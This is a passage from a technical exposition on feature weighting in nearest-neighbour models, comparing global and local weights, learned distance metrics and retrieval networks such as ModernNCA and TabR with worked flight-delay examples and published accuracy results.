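If all the weight is on x, the nearest case differs from the query in x by 1/(2 × 200) = 0.0025 on average. In the left half, the chance that a stripe boundary lies between them is 0.0025/0.04, or about 6%, so the accuracy there is about 94%. In the right half, the retrieved case can have any value of y, so the accuracy is 50%. Overall, the model classifies about 72% of queries correctly.

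Putting all the weight on y gives about 61% accuracy. Half of the retrieved cases then come from the left half, where y is unrelated to the class, so accuracy is only about 72% even in the right half. No other ratio of global weights beats the 72% from x alone.

Suppose the model uses x for queries in the left half and y for queries in the right half, and searches only the cases in the same half. Accuracy in the left half is still about 94%. In the right half, 100 cases are spread over the full height of the square, so the nearest one differs in y by 0.005 on average. The error there is 0.005/0.04, or 12.5%, so accuracy is 87.5%. Overall accuracy is about 91%, compared with 72% for the best global weights.

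The same calculation for larger stores shows at what size the theorems of Cover, Hart and Stone begin to help. These figures ignore small effects at the edges of the square.

| Stored cases | Equal weights | x alone | Weights chosen for each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 53% | 72% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 74% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 75% | over 99.9% |

Equal weights do well with enough cases, as the theorems imply, but they need about 7,200 to match the accuracy of separate weights with 200. Once the neighbours are close, ten times as many cases cut the error by a factor of about 3 with equal weights and by a factor of 10 with separate ones. The model that uses x alone can't exceed 75% accuracy, because a feature that matters has a weight of 0.

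The best global weights therefore depend on the size of the store. With 200 cases, giving up on the right half completely is better, while with 10,000, using both features is much better. A designer who chose the weights on a small store and never revisited them would limit accuracy as the store grew.

The loss also depends on how fine the pattern is compared with the spacing of the cases. If the stripes were 0.2 wide, equal weights would get about 90% right with 200 cases, and separate weights about 98%. Few real outcomes alternate as quickly as the narrow stripes. A flight-delay task has the same structure if previous-leg delay matters for late aircraft and congestion matters for punctual ones, but its regions are probably much broader and the loss smaller.

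Better ways of learning global weights wouldn't solve this problem. The class varies as much with x as with y when averaged over the whole square, so even perfectly estimated average slopes would lead to equal weights, the worst choice for 200 cases. A search that measures prediction errors could reach the 72% accuracy of using x alone, but no higher.

### Features that matter only in combination

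A single set of weights can fail even when the same features matter for every case. Suppose a flight leaves late only when the delay on its previous leg is longer than the spare time in its turnaround. The table compares a query with two stored flights.

| Flight | Previous-leg delay | Spare time | Delay minus spare time | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 40 min | 50 min | −10 min | on time |
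| F | 60 min | 70 min | −10 min | on time |
| G | 60 min | 30 min | 30 min | late |

Flight F is the better precedent because its aircraft also has 10 minutes to spare. But F and G both differ from the query by 20 minutes in each feature, so both have a squared distance of 400w₁ + 400w₂. No choice of weights can place F nearer than G, even if each region has its own weights.

The ideal neighbourhood would be a long, narrow diagonal strip along which delay and spare time rise together. Ellipses lined up with the axes can't match that shape. If the 200 cases in the square were labelled in diagonal stripes 0.04 wide, equal weights would again give about 53% accuracy, and every other ratio would do worse. Measuring distance only by the difference between x and y would give about 91% accuracy.

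A designer who knows that the difference matters can add it as a new feature with a large weight, and each prediction remains traceable. If the designer doesn't know this, a distance formula that also has weights for pairs of features can still tilt the ellipse.

Global weights can handle interactions between features when the store covers the relevant combinations densely. The earlier example with two yes-or-no conditions has only four combinations, so even a modest store will contain examples of each. Global weights work poorly when cases are sparse and the useful precedents lie along a diagonal.

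### What adapting costs

The stripes example gave the adaptive model an unfair advantage, because it was given where the halves met and which feature to use in each. A real model has to learn both from the same limited cases. *Instance-Based Learning* warns that stretching the axes differently across the space increases the risk of overfitting, where a model fits accidents in the stored data that don't recur, and gives this as the reason the approach is much less common.

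With two features and 100 cases in each half, the risk of choosing the wrong feature is small. In the left half, x predicts about 94% of the cases correctly and y about 50%, a gap far too large to be an accident. But suppose the 200 cases had 20 features and fell into ten regions, each with a single relevant feature. Each region would hold about 20 cases. If a useless feature's predictions were like coin tosses, it would have a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 right. With 19 useless features, the chance that at least one did so would be about 33%, so the model could easily choose the wrong feature in several regions.

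Learning which combinations of features matter can be just as demanding. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) reviews methods for tasks where the outcome depends on a few such combinations, such as the difference between two features. One approach fits a small linear model around each point to estimate the direction in which the outcome changes, but the number of cases needed for accurate estimates may grow exponentially with the number of features. According to the survey, a summary of these directions averaged over all the data may be easier to estimate than the direction at each point.

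The argument therefore needs a stronger condition than its four premises. A model with adaptive neighbourhoods will have a smaller error only if the store is large enough for the model to learn how to adapt, but small enough that global weights still increase the error. The range of store sizes that meet both conditions is wide in the stripes example, but it may not exist for a smooth task where the same features are relevant everywhere.

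### Other causes of error in k-NN

A weighted k-NN model can also be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to having one set of weights. In those cases, replacing global weights with local ones won't help much.

A plain average treats the outcome as constant across the neighbourhood. In the flight store, the two cases nearest to the query both followed a longer previous-leg delay (0.90 and 0.80, compared with 0.70). Their outcomes of 40 and 35 minutes suggest that take-off delay falls as previous-leg delay falls, but their average of 37.5 does not reflect this trend. A straight line through the two cases gives 30 minutes at 0.70, though two points are too few to trust such a line. *Locally weighted regression* is more reliable when there are more neighbours. It fits a small linear model to the cases around each query, using the same weighted distance to find them.

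An average also can't fall outside the range of the outcomes it includes. No stored flight left more than 40 minutes late, so the model can't forecast a longer delay, even if the aircraft arrives three hours late. Switching to a tree ensemble may not solve this, because its forecasts also stay constant beyond the most extreme splits it has learned.

Noise in the outcomes matters most when k is small. With k = 1, the model copies any recording error or unusual event in the nearest case, which is why its error can approach 18% when the best possible error is 10%. A larger k averages out much of the noise but also widens the neighbourhood. In the stripes example with all the weight on x, the tenth nearest case is about 0.025 away in x, more than half the width of a stripe. Global weights can therefore limit accuracy more when the data are noisy, because averaging out the noise requires using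 more distant cases.

Redundant features, such as the same delay in both minutes and seconds, can also cause errors, but global weights can prevent them. Halving the weight on each copy restores the right distances, so these errors come from how the program learned the weights.

A designer can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and measuring the error on flights that played no part in the choice. If a local linear fit reduces the error while the weights stay fixed, the plain average was part of the problem. If a larger k reduces it, noise was probably part of the problem. To test the global weights, the designer can learn one set of weights for late-arriving aircraft and another for punctual ones, then compare the error with that of a model that uses a single set. Both models should search for neighbours within each group separately, because otherwise the improvement might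 come from the split and not from the weights.

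## Weights that change from region to region

*Local weights* are feature weights that differ by region, class or individual case. For example, a designer might learn one set for late-arriving aircraft and another for punctual ones. Each set has to suit only some of the flights, but the program must learn more weights from the same store. Suppose the store holds 10,000 flights with 42 features each, as in Ahmed and colleagues' data, and two classes, "late" and "not late".

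| Scheme | Numbers to learn | In this store |
|---|---|---|
| One global set | features | 42 |
| One set per class | classes × features | 84 |
| One set per ordered pair of classes | classes² × features | 168 |
| One set for each of four regions | regions × features | 168 |
| Four shared sets, mixed separately for each case | 4 × features + 4 × cases | 40,168 |
| One set per case | cases × features | 420,000 |

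The figure for regions leaves out the boundaries between them, which the program also has to learn unless the designer sets them.

When each region has its own weights, the program can choose a set by the query's position and use it for every distance it measures for that query. The trace then still has a single list of weights, but forecasts can change abruptly at a boundary. Suppose the program uses the four flights from the earlier examples, with weights of 4 for previous-leg delay and 0.25 for congestion when the query's aircraft arrived more than 36 minutes late, and the reverse otherwise. With k = 2 and congestion of 0.25, the program retrieves A and B for a query just above the boundary and forecasts 37.5 minutes, but retrieves A and C for a query just below it and forecasts 22.5 minutes.

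When weights vary by class or by case, each distance usually uses the stored flight's weights, because the query's class is still unknown. The distances from one query to two stored flights may then use different weights, which makes them harder to compare.

### Weights attached to stored cases

Multiplying all global weights by the same number does not change which cases the model retrieves, but the overall size of local weights matters. Suppose A and B use weights of 4 and 0.25, while C and D use weights one sixteenth as large, so the ratio between the two weights is the same for all four flights. The squared distances to C and D shrink to 0.09 and 0.07, so C and D become the two nearest flights and the forecast for the original query falls from 37.5 to 6.5 minutes. A program can avoid this by making every set of weights add up to the same total.

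Even when weights have equal totals, a case's weights can affect queries far from it. Suppose C and D, whose aircraft arrived nearly on time, have weights of 0.25 for previous-leg delay and 4 for congestion. These weights may suit comparisons with other punctual flights. But they make C's squared distance from the query 0.25 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.10. C is then the nearest flight, although its aircraft arrived only 6 minutes late and the query's arrived 42 minutes late. With k = 2, the model averages C and B and forecasts 20 minutes.

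Aha and Goldstone (1990) described this problem in *Learning Attribute Relevance in Context in Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*. Their solution mixes the case's own weight on each feature with a weight shared by all cases:

weight used = s × own weight + (1 − s) × shared weight, where s = √(1 − difference on that feature)

The more the query and the case differ on a feature, the more the shared weight counts. If the shared weights are 4 and 0.25, C's weight on previous-leg delay rises from 0.25 to about 1.63. C's squared distance becomes 0.60, and the forecast returns to 37.5 minutes.

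Aha and Goldstone built on the Generalized Context Model, a psychological model by Robert Nosofsky in which every remembered example votes on the category of a new one, and its vote shrinks exponentially with distance. They compared four versions of the model: equal weights, one learned set of weights, one set per category, and one set for each combination of stored example and category. They tested these on artificial data with features drawn at random between 0 and 1, and averaged the results over 20 pairs of 250-example training sets and 100-example test sets.

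In the first test, only one of ten features mattered, and the version with one learned set of weights was significantly more accurate over the course of training than the version with equal weights. In the second, the program had to learn four categories, each depending on a different feature. In the single set, each of the four relevant features ended up with a weight of 0.25, which suited none of the categories, and using a separate set for each category did significantly better. In the third, each category had five separate parts, each defined by an extreme value of a single feature. Using a separate set for each example was significantly more accurate than using one for each category (p < 0.002).

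The version with separate weights for each example did as well on the first two tests as the simpler versions designed for them, so the extra weights did no visible harm. With ten features, 250 examples and four categories, it had 10,000 example-specific weights, whereas one set per category would have only 40. Aha and Goldstone acknowledged that the number of parameters was "enormous" and that the model doesn't need them when relevance stays constant. But the categories in these tests followed exact rules, and so many weights are most likely to cause trouble when the stored outcomes contain errors.

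### Do people weight features by region?

In *Concept Learning and Flexible Weighting*, Aha and Goldstone (1992) tested whether people change their weights in this way. Across two experiments, forty undergraduates learned to sort pictures of a square with a line in it into categories A and B. The square had one of eight sizes and the line one of eight positions. In the first experiment, the six training pictures with large squares had lines towards the right, and the exact position of the line decided the category. The six with small squares had lines towards the left, and the exact size of the square decided the category. After learning these twelve pictures, the participants sorted all 64 combinations of size and position.

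Four new pictures were equally close to examples of both categories, so the answers depended on how people weighted the features. Near the small squares, 90% of participants went by size on both pictures. Near the large squares, 70% went by the position of the line on one picture and 80% on the other. The second experiment moved the two groups of pictures to check that participants hadn't simply found certain sizes or positions easier to tell apart. Between 85% and 90% again used the feature that mattered in the picture's part of the space.

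The model with separate weights for each example matched the majority on all eight of these pictures, while the model with one learned set of weights matched on two and the model with equal weights on four. Over all 64 pictures, the predictions of the model with separate weights correlated at 0.81 and 0.85 with people's average answers in the two experiments. The other two models' correlations were between 0.65 and 0.68. Aha and Goldstone acknowledge that the model with separate weights benefited from having six adjustable settings, compared with four and three for the others.

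The experiments are good evidence that people sometimes weight a feature differently in different regions, but they don't show that people keep separate weights for each remembered example. In the first experiment, 15 of the 20 participants said they looked at the size of the square first, then examined the line if the square was large or the exact size if it was small. This two-step rule is closer to having two regions with one important feature each. Aha and Goldstone proposed models with weights per region as future work but didn't test one here.

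### Choosing features case by case

The simplest local weights are either 0 or 1, so the program only decides which features to keep for each case. The RC algorithm, introduced by Pedro Domingos in 1997, starts with every feature in every case. It takes a case, finds the nearest other case of the same class and removes from the first case the features on which the two clearly differ. Numeric values clearly differ if they are more than one standard deviation apart. RC keeps the change if it improves leave-one-out accuracy and otherwise stops simplifying that case.

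Domingos compared RC with two standard methods that choose the same features for every case. *Forward selection* starts with no features and adds them one at a time, while *backward selection* starts with all of them and removes them one at a time. RC was more accurate than each method on 20 of 24 datasets, by an average of about 3 percentage points over forward selection and 2 over backward selection. Its advantage tended to be larger on datasets where it had kept different features for different cases, though the correlations were modest (0.36 and 0.44).

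These comparisons don't test the best global weights. Forward and backward selection can only keep or drop a feature, so part of RC's advantage might disappear against the continuous weights that often did better in Wettschereck and colleagues' comparison.

RC did badly on records of 90 patients recovering from surgery, where most features appeared to be irrelevant for every patient. Its accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 68.5% for forward selection and 68.0% for backward selection, and always predicting the most common class would have beaten all three. Removing a useless feature from all cases at once can correct many predictions, so the improvement is detectable even in noisy data. Removing it from one case affects only the few predictions that depend on that case, so a few coincidences can hide the benefit.

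RC usually removed most features from a small number of cases, and those cases decided most of the predictions. A case with only two features left works much like a rule with two conditions. This can shorten the trace, but the case is a precedent in a much narrower sense than a full record.

### Weights for classes and pairs of classes

Giving each class its own set of weights adds few numbers to the model and may identify useful features that a global set can miss. Relief scores a feature by summing contributions from every class. In an example from Marchiori, one feature scores −6 for the first class and 6 for the second, while another scores 6 and −6. Both totals are 0, so Relief would discard both features even though each matters for one class.

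Marchiori found a less extreme version of this in breast cancer records. Tumour size scored highly for patients whose cancer returned but negatively for the others, and the combined score ranked it below age and menopause. However, k-NN was less accurate on these records with features ranked by a single class's scores than with features ranked by the combined scores. Marchiori didn't test a distance with separate weights for each class, so this result shows only that features that characterise one class can be poor at separating the two.

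*The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (Ye, 2018) goes further and gives each ordered pair of classes its own weights. For example, the weights from "not late" to "late" describe how late flights typically differ from punctual ones. To classify a query, the program tries each class in turn as the query's label, compares the query with every stored case using the weights for that pair of classes, and takes a vote among the highest-scoring comparisons. Weights between different classes can be negative, so a large difference can raise the score.

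Ye compared this method with global weights over 100 random splits of three datasets, with k = 1. The second pair of columns gives the accuracy when Ye removed every case of one class from the store after training.

| Data | Pairs of classes, full store (%) | Global weights, full store (%) | Pairs of classes, one class removed (%) | Global weights, one class removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 88.9 | 93.8 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
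| Cleveland heart disease | 61.1 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 45.2 |
| Breast cancer | 82.8 | 94.7 | 62.7 | 62.4 |

Accuracy on full stores was 12 points lower on the breast cancer data and 15 points lower on the heart disease data, although the paper's abstract describes it as slightly lower. Ye attributes the loss to the training method, which could put nearly all the weight on one feature and had no reliable way to correct this. In one run on the iris data, a class ended up with a weight of 3.997 on one feature and 0.001 on each of the other three.

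The method is most useful when a class is missing from the store. On artificial data with four well-separated classes, removing two of them reduced its accuracy only from 94.6% to 94.1%, while accuracy with global weights fell from 100% to 49.8%. When the classes overlapped heavily, the method was slightly less accurate than global weights, whether or not any classes were missing.

Ye suggests that these weights offer a new kind of explanation, in which the query belongs to a class because it differs from other cases in the way that members of that class do. A person could recompute such a prediction, but the retrieved case may have the opposite outcome. If the program had deleted all late flights, it could still forecast a late departure by comparing the query with a punctual flight. The evidence for that forecast would exist only in the learned weights, so an auditor would have no stored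 late flight to support it.

### A neural network built as k-NN

In *Network Implementation of CBR*, Ye, Leake and colleagues (2024) built a neural network whose steps correspond to those of k-NN. The network learns its weights by gradient descent, but still makes each prediction by comparing the query with stored cases. The first version could use either one set of feature weights for all cases or a separate set for each case. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) introduces an option between these two.

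The 2025 model multiplies the difference on each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a distance. It then gives every case an *activation*, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the case counts:

activation = σ( 8 × (range − distance) / B − 4 ), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Each case has its own range, which starts at B and changes during training. Before training, a case identical to the query has an activation of about 0.98, one at distance B/2 has 0.5, and one at distance B has 0.02. The model multiplies each activation by a learned weight for the whole case, adds up the results for each class and predicts the class with the largest total.

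For example, with feature weights of 4 and 0.25 and unsquared differences, flight A is 0.825 away from the query. If A's range, B, is 1.2, its activation is 0.18. If training increases the range to 1.8, the activation rises to 0.92 without any change in the feature weights. The range therefore lets some cases influence a wider area than others, which ordinary k-NN cannot do.

In this model, k only sets the starting range, B, which is the average distance from a case to its k-th nearest neighbour before training. Because activations fall almost to zero beyond the range, a query far from every stored case activates hardly any of them, whereas ordinary k-NN would retrieve k cases however distant. The model still predicts the class with the largest total, even when all totals are tiny, so a designer would need to add a threshold to make it decline such queries.

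### Mixing a few shared sets

The 2025 model gives all cases access to a few shared sets of weights. Each case also has one coefficient per set, and its own weight on a feature is

coefficient 1 × weight in set 1 + coefficient 2 × weight in set 2 + …

Suppose one set of weights is (4, 0.25) and the other is (0.25, 4). A flight with coefficients 1 and 0 uses the first set, and one with coefficients of 0.5 each uses a weight of about 2.1 for both features. A function keeps the values in the shared sets positive or close to zero. The published formula doesn't restrict the coefficients in this way, so a negative coefficient could produce a negative weight and make a larger difference count as a closer match.

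Mixing saves parameters only when there are many more features than shared sets. With 1,000 cases and 64 features, four shared sets require 256 weights and 4,000 coefficients, while giving each case its own set requires 64,000 weights. If there are only two features, mixing four sets requires 4,008 numbers, about twice the 2,000 needed for separate sets. Even with a single shared set, each case has a coefficient that scales all its weights, so this version is less restricted than ordinary k-NN with global weights.

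### Results on stripes and ordinary tables

Ye and colleagues tested the model on two artificial datasets with striped classes. In the first, with 110 cases, only x matters. In the second, with 220 cases, x matters in one region and y in the other, as in the earlier stripes calculation. The table gives the average accuracy over ten splits. The column for the 2024 model shows the better of its results with global and separate weights, and the last column shows the results for an ordinary neural network with four hidden layers.

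| Data | Starting k | One shared set (%) | Four shared sets (%) | 2024 model (%) | Neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, only x matters | 1 | 94.5 | 96.4 | 91.8 | 78.2 |
| | 5 | 80.0 | 98.2 | | |
| Stripes, x or y by region | 1 | 76.4 | 92.3 | 96.8 | 67.3 |
| | 5 | 71.8 | 93.2 | | |
| Wine | 1 | 92.2 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 83.6 |
| | 5 | 83.8 | 84.3 | | |
| Iris flowers | 5 | 98.0 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
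| Breast cancer | 5 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 95.1 |
| Balance | 5 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 99.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.3 |

On the stripes with two regions, four sets of weights improved accuracy by 16 points when k started at 1 and by 21 points when it started at 5. With two or more sets, the model learned one that ignored x and another that ignored y, which is the correct solution. Ye and colleagues attribute the 2024 model's even higher score to its separate weights for each case. Each test split had only about 22 cases, so the difference between 92.3% and 96.8% is one prediction per split.

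Neighbourhood components analysis reached 98.1% when only x mattered, but it failed on the stripes with two regions, as expected of a method that learns a single transformation for the whole space.

The first striped dataset also shows that extra sets can help for a reason unrelated to regions. One set is enough when only x matters, yet from a starting k of 5 the model reached only 80.0% with one set and 98.2% with four. The results with one set varied widely between splits, so training seems to have sometimes failed to find good weights. The single set starts with equal weights and the four sets start with random ones, and the random start may have made good weights easier to find. Some of the improvement on the stripes with two regions may have the same cause.

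On the ordinary datasets, extra sets made little difference. Ye and colleagues write that adding sets consistently improved performance, but accuracy fell slightly on iris flowers and breast cancer and rose by no more than 1 point on balance and digits. These changes are smaller than the variation between splits. Accuracy on wine rose by 5 points from a starting k of 1, but Hocke and Martinetz had made plain k-NN accurate on wine just by rescaling the features, so local weights may not be necessary there.

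The balance data record which way a scale tips, which depends on weight times distance on each side. The ordinary neural network did best on these data, at 99.4%. This result is consistent with the earlier example of delay and spare time, which local weights couldn't solve either.

The published accuracies are probably somewhat too high. Ye and colleagues tried various values of k and numbers of sets until they found the best performance, and they stopped training when accuracy on the test cases stopped improving. They explain that the smaller datasets had too few cases for a separate validation set. They used the same stopping rule for every model they ran, but a model with more settings to try has more chances to score well by luck. Such luck could easily explain a difference of 1 point, but probably not one of 16 or 21 points.

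### Results on images and text

For images, Ye and colleagues used a small neural network to turn each picture into 128 numbers, then compared these numbers instead of the pixels. They either trained this network first and kept it fixed, or trained it together with the k-NN part. They tested the model on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and SVHN, a set of digits from house numbers. Every version of the new model in the table used a single shared set of weights.

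| Method | Photographs (%) | House numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small image network alone | 68.9 | 87.5 |
| Plain k-NN on pixels | 33.9 | 46.9 |
| Plain k-NN on the fixed network's output | 64.7 | 86.9 |
| New model on the fixed network's output | 58.5 | 75.0 |
| New model trained together with the network, 500 cases per query | 68.8 | 86.7 |
| New model trained together with the network, 2,000 cases per query | 67.5 | 84.1 |

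The model almost matched the image network alone when trained jointly with it, but with a fixed network it did much worse than plain k-NN on the same 128 numbers, despite having far more adjustable parameters. Ye and colleagues attribute the poor result to overfitting, to a fixed network that had not been trained to support comparisons between cases, and to sampling only 500 cases per query, since plain k-NN searched all of them. The sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the jointly trained model did slightly worse with 2,000 cases than with 500.

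The text tests used sentences from film reviews and four shared datasets. With five levels of sentiment, the jointly trained model was 36.8% accurate, compared with 37.6% for a text network alone and 35.2% for plain k-NN on that network's output. With only positive and negative, the jointly trained model scored 76.3%, the text network 77.6% and plain k-NN 78.2%. The new model reached 78.5% with the text network fixed, so overfitting wasn't a problem there.

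Ye and colleagues also tried more than one shared set of weights on the image and text data and found no significant difference from using one. They suggest that a network with 128 or more outputs can represent different patterns in different outputs, while a table with two features has to reuse the same features in every region. This is plausible, especially with joint training. A network can produce one output that responds to x only in the left half of the striped square and another that responds to y only in the right half, so one set of weights is enough. But they didn't test the explanation directly, for example by reducing the number of outputs to see whether extra sets began to help.

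### What happens to the trace

The 2024 paper describes the model as fully interpretable as a k-NN method. In principle, a person can still recompute each prediction, but the trace needs more than the nearest cases and one list of weights. It also needs each case's coefficients, range and case weight, and a list of the cases the program sampled for that query. Every sampled case contributes to the total, even if most contribute almost nothing.

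A short list of the most active cases can therefore fail to explain the prediction. In one film-review example, the model correctly labels "I loved looking at this movie" as positive. The two most active cases are a review labelled "very positive", with an activation of 0.47, and one labelled "negative", with 0.17. Neither has the predicted label, so the total for "positive" must have come from weaker cases that the explanation doesn't show. Ye and colleagues consider this explanation intuitive because one of the reviews is so similar to the query, but they leave a formal evaluation of interpretability to future work.

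Local weights also change what "near" means. In the earlier example, the previous-leg delay of C's aircraft was 36 minutes shorter than the query's, but C still became the nearest flight because its own weight on that feature was small. An analyst could see this by reading C's weights, but would have to read a separate list for every retrieved flight, which is 210 weights instead of 42 when k = 5 and there are 42 features.

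Giving each case its own weights also makes the store harder to maintain. The program must learn weights for tonight's flight from very little evidence before it can use the flight as a case, and a recording error could distort those weights as well as the outcome. Ye and colleagues suggest giving a new case its neighbours' weights, which would avoid retraining, but they haven't tested this.

A person could read two or three shared sets of weights, but they are easy to interpret only if each case relies mainly on one set, and nothing in the 2025 model encourages this. Different shared sets can also produce identical weights. A case with weights of 3 and 1 could combine the sets (1, 0) and (0, 1) with coefficients of 3 and 1, or the sets (1, 1) and (1, 0) with coefficients of 1 and 2. The distances would be the same, but a reader would infer two regions with one relevant feature each from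 the first pair of sets and not from the second. The final weights of each retrieved case are therefore safer to interpret than the shared sets.

Sets of weights tied to regions that people can name avoid this ambiguity. An air traffic specialist could read one list of weights for late-arriving aircraft and another for punctual ones, and correct the second list without affecting forecasts for late ones. Most participants in the experiment with squares and lines described their own reasoning in a similar way.

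## Learned representations in place of weighted features

Local weights can't help when a flight leaves late only because the delay on its previous leg exceeds the spare time in its turnaround. A program with a *learned representation* deals with such cases by computing new coordinates from the original features and measuring distance in those coordinates. It still predicts from neighbours, so a person can often see which cases it used, but the weights on named features usually disappear.

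### Weights for pairs of features

The smallest step beyond one weight per feature is to add a weight for each pair of features. With two features, the squared distance becomes

d² = m₁₁δ₁² + m₂₂δ₂² + 2m₁₂δ₁δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the differences between the query and the case. With more features, the m values fill a square matrix M, and the formula is d² = (q − c)ᵀM(q − c). This is a *Mahalanobis distance*, after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, whose original matrix came from the spread of the data. Learned versions choose M to improve predictions, with the restriction that no squared distance can be negative.

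In the earlier example, the query flight had a previous-leg delay of 40 minutes and 50 minutes of spare time. Flight F (60 and 70) left on time, and flight G (60 and 30) left late. In units of ten minutes, F differs from the query by 2 and 2, and G by 2 and −2. With m₁₁ = m₂₂ = 1 and m₁₂ = −0.9, the distances are as follows.

| Flight | From delay | From spare time | From the pair | Squared distance |
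|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 4 | −7.2 | 0.8 |
| G | 4 | 4 | 7.2 | 15.2 |

F is now much nearer than G, which no pair of separate weights could achieve. If m₁₂ were −1, the distance would depend only on delay minus spare time.

The entries of M no longer show how important each feature is. Delay and spare time both have an entry of 1, as they would with equal weights, yet the ranking of F and G is different. Delay alone contributes 4 to F's total of 0.8, so its contribution cannot be read as a share of the total. Redundant features make this worse. If a store held the same scaled delay in two columns, entries of 100 for each column and −100 for the pair would add 100δ² + 100δ² − 200δ² = 0 to every distance, so both columns would look important but have no influence. The matrix is also large, with 903 separate entries for a flight model with 42 features.

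The other half of the trace, the cases, stays intact. Anyone with M and the store can still recompute a forecast, remove a case or calculate Shapley credits. The boundary between two stored cases is also still flat, so the closest counterfactual remains easy to compute.

*Large-margin nearest neighbours*, which Kilian Weinberger, John Blitzer and Lawrence Saul introduced in 2005, is a well-known way to learn M. For each stored case i, it picks a few nearby cases j of the same class and minimises

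Σ d(i, j)² + C Σ max(0, 1 + d(i, j)² − d(i, l)²)

where l runs over the cases of other classes and C is a constant. The first sum pulls each j closer to i. The second penalises every l that isn't at least 1 farther away than j. Suppose the query flight joined the store after leaving on time, with F as a j and G as an l. With separate weights, F and G are always equally far away, so max(0, …) is stuck at 1 for these three flights. With the matrix above, it is 0.

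How the program learns M can matter as much as the formula. *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2024) improved neighbourhood components analysis one change at a time and ranked the versions alongside an ordinary neural network on 27 classification datasets. The standard version had an average rank of 4.40, where 1 is best, and the final version had 2.96, slightly better than the neural network's 3.00.

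The first change let the method compute more coordinates than there were features, which improved the rank from 4.40 to 3.71. The extra coordinates don't allow any new distances, because a matrix M can already express them all, so the gain must have come from easier training. The last change replaced the usual vote of k neighbours with a weighted vote of every stored case. This improved the rank from 3.19 to 2.96, but the trace then had to include every stored case.

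### Coordinates from a neural network

A matrix treats the whole space in the same way, so it can't represent an effect that starts only at some threshold. Suppose a flight leaves late by the amount its delay exceeds its spare time, if at all. The ideal coordinate is then max(0, delay − spare time). If the query has 10 minutes of spare time left after its delay and another flight has 55, both get 0 and match perfectly. A matrix that uses delay minus spare time would place them 45 minutes apart. Many neural networks consist largely of units that compute max(0, …) of a weighted sum, so a network can learn this coordinate and combine it with hundreds of others.

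ModernNCA, the main model that Ye, Yin and colleagues proposed, uses such a network, φ, to compute the coordinates. It then averages the outcomes of all stored cases with the same kind of soft weighting as neighbourhood components analysis, except that it doesn't square the distances. During training, it compares each batch of queries with only a random part of the store. This saves time, and sampling 30% to 50% of the store also gave better predictions than using all of it.

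With a learned representation, the prediction still splits exactly into one share per case, so an analyst could see that flight F supplied 12% of a forecast. But there are no longer weights on named features to explain that share. The reason would be that F and the query are close in coordinates that each mix many features, in proportions that vary across the space.

Ye, Yin and colleagues tested ModernNCA on 300 datasets, 200 for classification and 100 for numeric outcomes. The table gives the percentage of datasets on which ModernNCA was significantly better than another method, not significantly different, or significantly worse.

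| Compared with | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain k-NN | 79 | 7 | 14 |
| Random forest | 57 | 18 | 26 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 49 | 19 | 32 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 45 | 23 | 32 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 38 | 27 | 35 |

On these data, a nearest-neighbour method with learned coordinates matches the best boosted trees, which are ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Plain k-NN was still better on about 42 datasets. The comparison doesn't measure how much global weights reduce accuracy, because it includes no k-NN model with one well-learned weight per feature. Such weights might provide some of the gain over plain k-NN.

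The neural network may also matter less than expected. Ye, Yin and colleagues compared four designs for φ on 45 datasets. For classification, the average rank was 2.33 with the chosen network and 2.78 with a linear version. For numeric outcomes the gap was smaller, at 2.33 and 2.43. The linear version is still more flexible than a matrix on the original features, because it first passes each numeric feature through a set of curved functions.

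### TabR

*TabR* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2023), a slightly older model, departs further from k-NN by placing a retrieval step in the middle of a neural network. The network computes coordinates for the query, finds the 96 nearest training cases and gives each a share that shrinks with squared distance. Each case contributes a coded version of its outcome plus a correction that depends on how it differs from the query. The network adds the result to its own description of the query and passes the sum through further layers.

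Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of distance. On California house prices, an ordinary network had an error of 0.499. Retrieval using the similarity measure of most attention-based networks lowered the error only to 0.489, even when the retrieved cases included their outcomes. That measure is a dot product between query and case vectors that are computed differently. Computing both vectors the same way and using Euclidean distance reduced the error to 0.418.

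The next table compares TabR with k-NN, and ensembles of five TabR models with ensembles of XGBoost models. Lower is better for error.

| Data | k-NN | TabR | XGBoost ensemble | TabR ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (error) | 0.588 | 0.400 | 0.432 | 0.391 |
| Diamond prices (error) | 0.256 | 0.133 | 0.136 | 0.131 |
| Weather (error) | 2.296 | 1.690 | 1.769 | 1.661 |
| Relevance of search results (error) | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.741 | 0.748 |
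| Forest type (accuracy, %) | 92.7 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 97.7 |
| Income group (accuracy, %) | 83.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |

The gap between k-NN and boosted trees is large on most of these datasets, and TabR matches or beats the trees on all but the search data. On a separate set of 43 tasks that other researchers had used to show that trees were superior, the TabR ensemble beat XGBoost on 26, tied on 14 and lost on 3. TabR took much longer to train, and on the weather data one model needed about an hour, compared with two minutes for XGBoost.

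Some of this gap can close without a neural network. Gorishniy and colleagues also tested DNNR, a 2022 method that adjusts each neighbour's outcome using a local estimate of how the outcome changes with the features. Its error was 0.430 on house prices and 0.145 on diamonds, closing most of the gap between k-NN and TabR, but it did not improve results on the search data. This fits the earlier point that a plain average causes errors of its own, whatever the weights are.

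### Can these models name the cases they used?

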